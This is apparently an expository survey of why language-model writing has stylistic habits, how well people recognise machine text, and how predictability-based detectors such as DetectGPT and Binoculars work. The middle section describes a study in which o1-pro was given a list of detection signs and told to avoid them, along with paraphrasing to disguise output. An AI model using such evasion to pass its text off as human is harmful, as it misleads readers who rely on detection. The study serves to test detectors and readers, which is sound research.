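The effect resembles a low temperature setting, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the model. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove it, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

Typicality bias can explain why so many machine-written stories are alike, but it doesn't easily explain the overuse of "underscore". The bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which never makes a rarer answer more likely than a more common one of equal quality. A word that the base model seldom used should therefore have become rarer, unless it was already the most likely choice in the few places where it fitted.

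Like preferences, the example answers that developers use earlier in post-training can narrow a model's choices. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while two sizes of the open model OLMo-2 wrote stories. In the smaller model, training on examples reduced it by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the larger one, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. Sometimes a habit has an identifiable source in the examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a cliché involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

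### Em dashes and Markdown

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that the em dashes in models' writing are a remnant of Markdown. Much of the text that models learn from, such as software documentation, uses Markdown. In this format, a hyphen starts a list item and a row of hyphens draws a line between sections. On this account, models learn to put a dash between units of meaning. When asked for plain prose, they then drop the headings and bullet points but keep the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

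To test this, Freeburg had twelve models write 1,000-word essays, with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type from every model's essays. Four models then repeated the task with a further instruction not to use em dashes. The table shows how many em dashes they used per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 |
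|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 8.46 | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.66 |
| No Markdown | 0.19 | 8.20 | 0.15 | 4.75 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 0.00 | 3.86 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12.

GPT-4.1 behaved as the hypothesis predicts, but Claude did not. Asking Claude to avoid Markdown was enough to remove almost all of its em dashes. Freeburg attributes such differences to each company's post-training, and concedes that this makes the account hard to falsify because it can explain both high and low rates.

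Under the hypothesis, the tendency also exists before post-training. Freeburg's evidence for this is a base version of Llama 3.1, which produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000. This is far below the human average, so the base model shows no excess for post-training to amplify. Meta's post-trained version produced none. Counting how often dashes mark boundaries in the training data would be a more direct test, but Freeburg leaves this to future work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has instead suggested that models picked up em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books. Another possible explanation is that raters think em dashes look educated.

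### "Not X but Y"

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) gives two reasons why models write sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." (Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself to say something stronger.) First, models learn the pattern from the many advertisements and motivational posts on the web. Second, raters reward it because it sounds confident. Boggia adds that a model can't go back and delete a flourish as a human writer can, though this would only amplify a habit the model already had.

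Boggia calls this explanation inferential. It extends Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction, and nobody has measured how much of the pattern comes from advertising. Boggia's measurements compare human writing with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, all post-trained, so they can't show when the habit arose. The models used the pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, against 14.9 in speeches by Lincoln and others. In informal answers to questions, they used it less than people did, at 1.3 against 8.2. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for testing seven genres. Still, a habit that is common in speeches and rare in casual answers looks more like a learned idea of how persuasive writing should sound than a fixed preference for certain words.

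The pattern also appears in Mandarin. *Not X, but When* (2026) studies it there and identifies biases in the people or systems that evaluate answers as a possible origin.

### Do base models already have the style?

Mahapatra disputes the preference-training account altogether, on the grounds that base models diverge from human text about as much as post-trained ones. The study counted 24 features, including headings, semicolons and "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. It divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of training text, so that a ratio of 1 means no difference. The averages for the four models tested in both versions were:

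| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The ratio rose in three of the four pairs. None of the changes was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.26 to 0.89, and Mahapatra concludes from this that post-training makes no difference. But a high p-value only means the test couldn't rule out chance. The averages are also very unstable, because a few rare features dominate them. Headings account for more than four-fifths of OLMo's 104.6. "Delve into" was so rare in the main comparison sample that it would have occurred only about 18 times in 30 million tokens, so even occasional use gives an enormous ratio.

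The comparison text is a bigger problem. All 15 prompts asked for essays on subjects such as remote work and climate change, while the comparison sample mixed every kind of document. Human essays on those subjects would also contain "in conclusion" far more often than the average web page or piece of code. A ratio above 1 therefore reflects the genre as well as any habit peculiar to machines. Juzek and Ward avoided this by comparing each continuation with the abstract's real second half.

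The two findings are compatible because context shift can explain why Mahapatra's base models differ from an average of all text, while the matched studies find that post-training adds a further difference from human writing of the same kind. Preferences alone don't easily explain why the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the comparison text. The essay prompts may be partly responsible, but the model may also have learned the phrase from chatbot prose, which was already plentiful on the web when Meta released the model in 2024. Pythia, a base model trained on a collection compiled before ChatGPT, had an average ratio of only 1.13, but it was also by far the smallest model in the study, so the low ratio may not be due to its older training data.

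### Why a more capable model can keep the style

A larger base model should imitate human writing better, but post-training rewards it for something other than imitation. If the reward favours confident phrasing or jargon, a more capable model may become better at producing them. Mahapatra found no clear relationship between a model's size and how far it diverged from the comparison text. In Boggia's speeches, the smallest Claude model used "not X but Y" at about the human rate, 15 times per 10,000 words, while the two larger ones used it 37 and 46 times.

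Newer models have the habit too. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Druck and colleagues, who compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 that nine recent models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, used phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" at roughly 12 times the human rate. Some of these contrasts are useful, so the figure includes more than empty flourishes.

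Language models write in this style by default, but they can often write differently when asked. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) found this with dialect in *Answering in the User's Variety*. When users wrote in African American English, a post-trained OLMo-2 model used the dialect's grammatical features at only 0.9% of their rate in authentic text. When users asked for the dialect, the figure was 56.7%.

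### Attempts to train the style away

Developers can't simply skip post-training. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, a language model judge rated post-trained continuations more fluent than base-model ones in about 94% of comparisons, and a small group of human judges also preferred them. Work on the problem so far has therefore focused on removing particular habits while keeping the other effects of post-training.

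To reduce its models' use of words such as "goblin", OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool's prompt. OpenAI's newer models also use far fewer em dashes. In Freeburg's main experiment, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. GPT-6 Astra's frequent use of contrasts suggests that removing one habit leaves others in place.

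A broader approach is to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer also had more jargon, vagueness or another of the five features, so that the reward model would stop rewarding those features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the original reward models hadn't favoured more than people did. Scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. The experiment didn't test whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward models would write less vaguely.

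Mahapatra tried intervening before post-training by penalising overconfident predictions while training small models from scratch. The strongest penalty made the output more varied but raised perplexity on human text from 48 to 787, meaning the model became far worse at predicting what people write. A much weaker penalty raised perplexity only to 54 and brought the average feature ratio closer to 1 than the strongest did.

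Boggia compared several ways to reduce "not X but Y" in Italian. A one-line instruction cut it by about 70% in Claude's speeches and argumentative essays. Training an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of plain and emphatic answers raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Training it on the plain answers alone cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7, which is also unusual because the human rate is about 12 to 14. When Boggia applied this last change at three-quarters strength, the model's argumentative essays used the pattern 12.3 times per 10,000 words, almost exactly as often as the human ones.

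## How well human readers recognise machine text

A reader usually has only one text to judge, while a program can count the habits of machine prose across thousands. Most studies find that ordinary readers' accuracy is close to chance, but a few individuals are right almost every time. These results can seem to conflict because the average for a large group hides its best members.

### Ordinary readers

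*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell machine-made text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the studies' 24 estimates of accuracy on text were clearly above 50%. One came from Hungarian readers of stories, who were right 66% of the time, and the other from people who had been warned they might be chatting with a machine.

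That count may understate readers' ability. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged, and about half of the text studies had 21 raters or fewer. With two raters, even a perfect score has a range that starts at 34%. Two people who assessed personal statements for a physical therapy programme therefore don't count as clearly better than chance, although they identified the machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. But several larger studies also found accuracy near 50%, including 53.2% for 151 consumers reading restaurant reviews and 49.9% for 60 trainee teachers reading student essays.

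*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, April 2026) reported similar results for news. Participants rated on a slider how likely it was that a person had written each fragment. Their ratings of human and machine fragments did not differ significantly. The six language models ranged from GPT-4o to small open models, but none stood out.

Two problems weaken this study, despite its 1,054 participants. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing, if the judgments were split in the same proportion. The totals are also inconsistent, because the paper states that every participant rated at least five fragments, which would give at least 5,270 judgments.

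People did somewhat better in an online game run by the company Dejan. Petrovic (2026), in *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, reports that players gave 1,636 answers over two days in July 2026 and got 64% right. Each question showed a passage by a journalist beside a language model's rewrite of it. Anyone could play, so the players were probably more interested in the subject than most readers, and perhaps better at it. Choosing between two passages is also easier than judging one alone. The share of pairs a reader gets right is roughly comparable to a detector's AUROC, so 64% corresponds to about 0.64.

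Accuracy varied widely between players. One player got 86 of 90 answers right, while another was right only 53% of the time over 130 answers. Players could have searched the web for the journalist's original, so the best scores may not all reflect skill. Answers given in under five seconds were right 55% of the time, and those that took 40 seconds or more were right 75% of the time. Reading slowly may help, or the better players may take more care.

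### Five readers who missed one article in 300

The best evidence that some people can reliably recognise machine text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and National Geographic. A language model wrote a counterpart to each article, given its title, subtitle and approximate length. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title, and decided whether a person or a model had written it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

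The 300 articles, half of them written by humans, came in five batches of 60. The machine articles in the first two batches were unmodified output from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o wrote the machine articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before answering, wrote the machine articles in the last two batches. For the final batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guidebook of the signs that their best readers looked for and told it to avoid them.

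Four readers who did not use language models for writing judged only the first batch. They caught 56.7% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, close to the 4.39 of the five experts, who frequently used language models for writing and judged all five batches. The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a machine article by o1-pro. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 2%.

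The recruitment for the study shows that frequent use of ChatGPT is not enough to make someone good at recognising machine text, despite what the study's title suggests. The first expert was the only one of five pilot readers to do well. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who often used language models and had a background in writing or editing, and tested them on five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the whole first batch, which was the requirement for joining the study. Including the first expert, five of the eleven people with this background qualified.

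Because the readers were chosen by their scores on the first batch, those scores overstate how well they would do on new articles. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and the majority vote missed only one of them. The study therefore shows how well carefully selected readers can do, rather than how well a typical heavy user of ChatGPT would do.

The table gives the percentage of machine articles that each expert and detector caught in each batch. The last column is the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged, averaged over the five batches.

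| Reader or detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding signs | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |
| Expert 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| Expert 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 12.0 |
| Expert 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Expert 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 |
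| Expert 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 2.0 |
| Pangram, version for humanized text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 2.7 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 23.3 | 2.0 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 93.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| RADAR | 66.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

(The paper prints an overall false-positive rate of 7.2% for Fast-DetectGPT, but the results for the separate batches average 2.0%.)

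The experts' majority vote was much more reliable than their individual judgements. On average, a single expert caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. Expert 3 caught only 16.7% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of those written to avoid the signs. Expert 2 flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch, and Expert 1 flagged seven of the 30 in the last batch. A vote corrects such errors as long as the readers make them on different articles. If five readers each misjudged 10% of articles, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong about only 0.9% of them. A teacher who suspects an essay usually judges it alone, without this correction.

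Only Pangram matched the panel. The open-source detectors did badly on text that someone had tried to disguise, though all except RADAR did well on plain GPT-4o output. Five expert readings of an article cost about $14 in total, and each expert read only 8 to 12 articles an hour, so a panel makes sense only for a few important cases.

A panel also had an advantage over chatbots, which has since disappeared. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to judge the articles itself. At best, it caught 78% of the machine articles and flagged 10.7% of the human ones. By late 2026, a simple prompt was enough, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found. On 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as the current version of Pangram. (One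 of the researchers works for Pangram Labs.)

The human-written articles in the expert study were professional journalism that editors had corrected. The experts might do worse on essays by students or second-language writers. The study also didn't test them on text that a person had drafted and a model had reworded.

### What good and poor readers looked for

The readers' explanations suggest that the non-experts failed because they had the wrong idea of how machines write. They treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of a machine, while the experts knew the particular words that chatbots overuse. The non-experts also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more errors. They also took neutral prose as a sign of a machine, which is a poor test for news articles.

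The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in about a quarter, and a lack of originality in nearly as many. They also noticed features that are hard to count, such as quotations in which every speaker sounds like the article's author. Each expert favoured certain clues, and only one paid attention to invented names, although an "Emily" or a "Sarah" appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

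Expert 3 failed to recognise o1-pro's text because they took contractions, slang and words such as "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them often. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article as machine-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word they associated with machine text, such as "delve" or "crucial".

### Whether people can learn the skill

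Russell and colleagues never told the experts which answers were wrong, so their study can't show whether training helps. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the original continuation of a human-written text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants chose the human passage and rated their confidence. Half of them, chosen at random, learned after every pair whether they had been right.

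Participants who received feedback got 65.1% of pairs right, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the group without feedback did not improve. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were also the most accurate, whereas participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating.

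Part of the gain from feedback probably came from dropping a bad rule. Participants without feedback did far better when they found the human passage easier to read than the machine one, which suggests that they took ease of reading as a sign of a human author. The effect was weaker in the group with feedback. A few people without feedback were wrong so consistently that they must have noticed a real difference between the passages but swapped the labels, a mistake that only a few corrections would fix.

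The improvement is real but small, and the experiment tested only one session with one model. Milička and colleagues set GPT-4o to always choose its most likely next token, which may have made its text easier to spot. Nobody knows whether the participants would keep the skill for a month or could apply it to another chatbot. In the Dejan game, players also learned the answer after each question, but Petrovic found no upward trend over a round's ten questions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reports that earlier training experiments with GPT-3 raised accuracy only to about 55%.

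Skill at recognising one model's text may carry over to another's. Four of Russell's experts had never used Claude, and three of them caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, who relied more on a list of suspicious words, caught 80%.

### Whether recognition is increasing

No published study appears to have properly tested the common claim that machine text is becoming easier to recognise. Researchers would need to give the same texts to comparable readers in different years. Ramos concludes that accuracy has not meaningfully improved over time, but the review covers only studies from 2025 and 2026, and comparing them with older research means comparing different tasks as well as different years.

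Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to 72 language models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Accuracy at judging who had written the prose was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Since the documents didn't change, the improvement must have come from the models. It is unknown whether human readers have improved at all.

Far more people have used a chatbot than in 2022, but frequent use alone doesn't seem to be enough to make someone good at recognising machine text. All of Russell's experts used a chatbot for writing at least weekly, yet Milička and colleagues found no link between how often participants used AI and how accurate they were, with or without feedback. The kind of use may explain the difference, since someone who edits chatbot prose for a living has to read it closely.

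Published lists of the signs of machine text, such as the one kept by Wikipedia's editors, should help readers who would otherwise look for the wrong things. No one has measured readers' accuracy before and after such a list became popular. The signs go out of date, and a reader who knows them can wrongly flag a human text, as the experts' mistakes over "delve" show.

An earlier study cited by Milička and colleagues found that readers were worse at recognising text from GPT-3 than from the older GPT-2. The experts' average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21 on o1-pro's, although their vote was still almost perfect. These experiments, like the news study, used models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show whether text from the chatbots of 2026 is easier or harder to recognise.

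People who write with a chatbot may produce slightly more human-looking text when they expect it to be checked. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared two groups of writers who had the same chatbot, one of which had been warned that detection software would check their work. When 251 judges compared texts from the two groups, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time.

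Readers may catch more machine text because they suspect everything more. Suppose a reader who can't tell the difference sees 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, and flags 20 of each as machine-written. A year later, after reading many articles about chatbots, the same reader flags 40 of each. The reader now catches twice as many machine texts but also makes twice as many false accusations, so accuracy is still 50%.

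Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, found that people who said they knew more about fake news were somewhat more likely to suspect that a machine had written what they read, but were hardly any more accurate. In the same team's *Can Humans Tell?*, however, people more familiar with fake news did judge better, so the relationship remains unclear.

Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, collected in early 2026, and found that 4.4% alleged that a machine had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books on generative AI and at most 5.7% in every other category. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" mainly as an insult for shallow writing. Later studies could use these figures as a baseline for changes in suspicion, but not for changes in readers' ability to recognise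 machine text, because Dibia did not establish who wrote the books.

### Noticing machine text without being asked

Nearly all of these experiments told people that some of the texts were machine-written. Outside a laboratory, a reader first has to think of that possibility. In one study in Ramos's review, people who knew that their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. The study had only 21 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

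Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied unprompted suspicion on a larger scale at the University of Michigan. They asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group nothing about who had written the email, a second that Alex had written every word, a third that a chatbot had, and a fourth that it could be either. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence.

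The researchers combined the ratings into a score with an average of zero. Alex scored 0.39 when participants believed that Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they knew a chatbot had. When they were told nothing about who wrote it, Alex scored 0.43, about the same as when they believed Alex was the author. Few in this uninformed group seem to have suspected a chatbot, since people evidently disliked machine-written messages and suspicion should have lowered their ratings.

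Mentioning the possibility lowered the score only to 0.13. If people who are unsure give a weighted average of the two ratings they would give if they knew, these scores imply how likely they thought it was that a chatbot had written the email:

$$p=\frac{0.13-0.39}{-0.94-0.39}\approx 0.2$$

Even after a reminder, participants acted as if there were about a one-in-five chance that the email was machine-written. Yet 45.7% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

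*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment, with 654 adults, seven months after the first to see whether people had become more sceptical, and found that they had not. This is the closest there is to a repeated measurement of whether people suspect machine text. The comparison is inexact because the second experiment included text-message apologies and a dating profile, and seven months is a short time. In an article on the University of Michigan's website, Molnar adds that people who often used chatbots themselves were no more likely to suspect others of using them.

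The messages were imaginary, and the set-up named Alex as the sender, which may have discouraged doubt. The researchers inferred suspicion from the ratings because asking about chatbots would have given the idea away. People may be more alert when a message is real and a lot depends on it. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers now look for machine text as part of their job, and that some see it in work students wrote themselves.

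Readers who know how someone normally writes may also become suspicious when the style changes. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Willison (2026), says that many emails from company founders now arrive in a punchy journalistic style, and that "no founder ever wrote this way before". Graham can compare these emails with those he has read over many years, while most people judging a stranger's text have no earlier writing to compare it with. But he can't count the machine-written emails he mistook for a founder's own.

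## Detectors that measure how predictable a text is

Two of the programs in the expert study, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, need no training examples of human or machine writing. They run a text through an ordinary language model and measure how well the model predicts it. A language model mostly picks words it gives a high probability, and models trained on similar material give high probabilities to similar words. Machine text should therefore be easy for another model to predict. People choose words to say something in particular, and any model will give some of those words a low probability.

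### Perplexity and burstiness

The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. If a text has $n$ tokens, and the model gives the $k$-th token the probability $p_k$ in view of the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

If a model gives the five tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, the natural logarithms of these numbers average −0.78, so the perplexity is $e^{0.78}$, or about 2.2. This is equivalent to a choice between about 2.2 equally likely tokens at every step. If less expected words in the second and fourth places have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, and the other probabilities stay the same, the average falls to −1.84 and the perplexity nearly triples, to about 6.3.

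The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. It relies on machine-written text having lower perplexity than human writing, and the difference can be large. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used the smallest GPT-2 model to score thousands of answers to questions, and found a median perplexity of 11.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.3 for people's.

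Burstiness measures how much predictability varies within a text, which a single perplexity score can't show because it is an average. One way to calculate it is to take the perplexity of each sentence, then divide the standard deviation by the mean. Four sentences with perplexities of 10, 12, 11 and 11 have a burstiness of 0.06, while 10, 60, 15 and 35 give 0.66. The idea is that people mix plain and odd sentences more than models do. Baidya and colleagues found burstiness to be one of the most useful measures in a trained detector that combined it with dozens of others, but this doesn't show how well it would work alone. Some detectors use variation in sentence length instead, and people call that burstiness too.

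### Word ranks

An improbable word raises a text's perplexity even when no probable word was available. In the earlier example, the most likely word after "The study found that" had a probability of only 8%, so a machine that picked it would still raise the perplexity. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) therefore uses each word's rank. The tool runs a text through a small GPT-2 model and sorts the vocabulary by probability at each position. It colours the actual word green if it was among the top 10 candidates, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. The reader then judges the text from the colours and a few charts. A page that is almost all green and yellow suggests that a machine wrote it.

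To check whether ranks carry more information than probabilities, the researchers took 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. A simple classifier that used the share of words in each colour band had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used the average probability. The 0.71 figure varied a lot with the choice of sources. The test also favoured ranks, because one of the machine sources was GPT-2 restricted to its top 40 candidates for each word, so few of its words would be red or purple.

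Thirty-five students on a language-processing course judged five texts without the tool's colours and then five with them, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Everyone did the unaided round first and had a short tutorial before the second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

### Altered copies of a text

Both perplexity and ranks judge a text by how predictable it is in absolute terms, which depends on its subject as well as its author. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with altered copies of itself, which share its subject. DetectGPT blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, Google's T5, fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times. A language model then computes the log-probability of the original $x$ and of each copy $\tilde{x}_i$, and the detector takes the difference:

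$$d=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Finally, it divides $d$ by the standard deviation of the copies' scores and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

The reasoning is that a model's own text already uses wording to which the model gives high probability, so almost any small change makes the text less probable. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities, so a change to their text may make it more or less probable. In a made-up example, a machine text has a log-probability of −120 and its altered copies average −132 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a score of 3. A human text at −150 whose copies average −151 with the same standard deviation scores only 0.25. The researchers describe this in terms of curvature because the machine text is at a local peak in probability.

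On news articles by five open models, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for scoring texts by their average log-probability. A threshold of about 0.1 on the unscaled difference also worked reasonably well for several kinds of writing, which suggests that comparing a text with its copies corrected for subject.

These results depended on scoring each article with the model that had written it, which made detection easier. Outsiders couldn't score text with ChatGPT because OpenAI didn't provide its probabilities. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a small open model for the scoring in *Fast-DetectGPT*, and DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.82 on ChatGPT's text and 0.62 on GPT-4's. The plain average log-probability, computed with the same small model, did better, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.82. DetectGPT was also slow because the model had to read every copy, and one set of tests took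 about 22 hours.

### Alternatives at each position

Bao and colleagues found a way to make the comparison without writing any copies. When a model reads a text, it produces a full list of probabilities at every position. Fast-DetectGPT keeps the text as it is and works out, from those lists, what log-probability a randomly drawn token would have had at each position. It then compares the actual tokens with that expectation:

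$$d=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\sum_{j}\sum_{v}q(v\mid x_{<j})\,\log p(v\mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p$ is the scoring model and $q$ is the model that supplies the alternatives, which can be the same as $p$. The symbol $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total log-probability of such random draws.

If a position has only four possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the expected log-probability of a random draw is −1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.60. The most likely token has a log-probability of −0.69, which is 0.45 above the expectation, and the least likely has −3.00, which is 1.85 below it. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text. Because it needs only one reading, it took about four minutes to do work that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

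Machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. When small open models computed the scores, the average AUROC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. On stories, the detector caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but catching 89% of GPT-4's meant a false-positive rate of nearly 10%. The test used only 150 human stories, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one or two stories wrongly flagged.

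### Surprise divided by expected surprise

Unusual prompts are a particular difficulty for predictability scores, because they lead to unusual words and the detector has only the answer, not the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer is unsurprising given the request, but without it, "capybara" and "astrophysics" in the same sentence look like the work of an imaginative person.

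Their detector, Binoculars, divides the surprise in the text by the surprise one would expect if a machine had been writing in the same place. It uses two versions of an open model called Falcon. In the formula, $A$ is the post-trained version and $B$ the base version:

$$\text{score}=\frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\log p_A(x_j\mid x_{<j})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\sum_{v}p_B(v\mid x_{<j})\,\log p_A(v\mid x_{<j})}$$

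The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity. The denominator is the log cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely tokens drawn from model $B$'s predictions are, on average, under model $A$. A score well below 1 means that the text's words were more predictable than a machine's would typically be, and Binoculars flags any text that scores below 0.901.

Once a story has introduced an astrophysicist capybara, both models spread their probabilities over many possible continuations. The actual words have low probabilities, but so would nearly anything else a machine might write there. The top and bottom lines rise together, and the ratio stays low. The table gives the scores for the capybara passage and four famous human texts. (The capybara's cross-perplexity follows from the other two numbers.)

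| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 | Yes |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | No |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | No |

A detector that used perplexity alone would rate Bob Dylan's song as far more machine-like than the capybara text. Binoculars correctly classifies the song as human-written and the capybara text as machine-written, though the song is only narrowly on the human side of the threshold.

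Binoculars caught 93% to 98% of ChatGPT's news articles, essays and stories at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Plain perplexity from the same model caught 65% to 86%, although its AUROC was at least 0.99 on all three, so a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at strict thresholds. The news test had 2,500 human texts, and 0.01% of that is a quarter of a text. In practice, the figure means that no human text was misclassified, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1%.

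Results for GPT-4 were again mixed. Binoculars missed 10% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing collection, but 58% of 129 new ones that the researchers generated in March 2024. It missed only 3% of the answers from Google's Gemini.

### Human text that looks predictable

Binoculars flagged the Constitution because it appears so often in language models' training data that they can reproduce it almost word for word. The detector flagged three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They point out that the score measures how likely a similar model is to produce the text, and a model could easily produce the Constitution.

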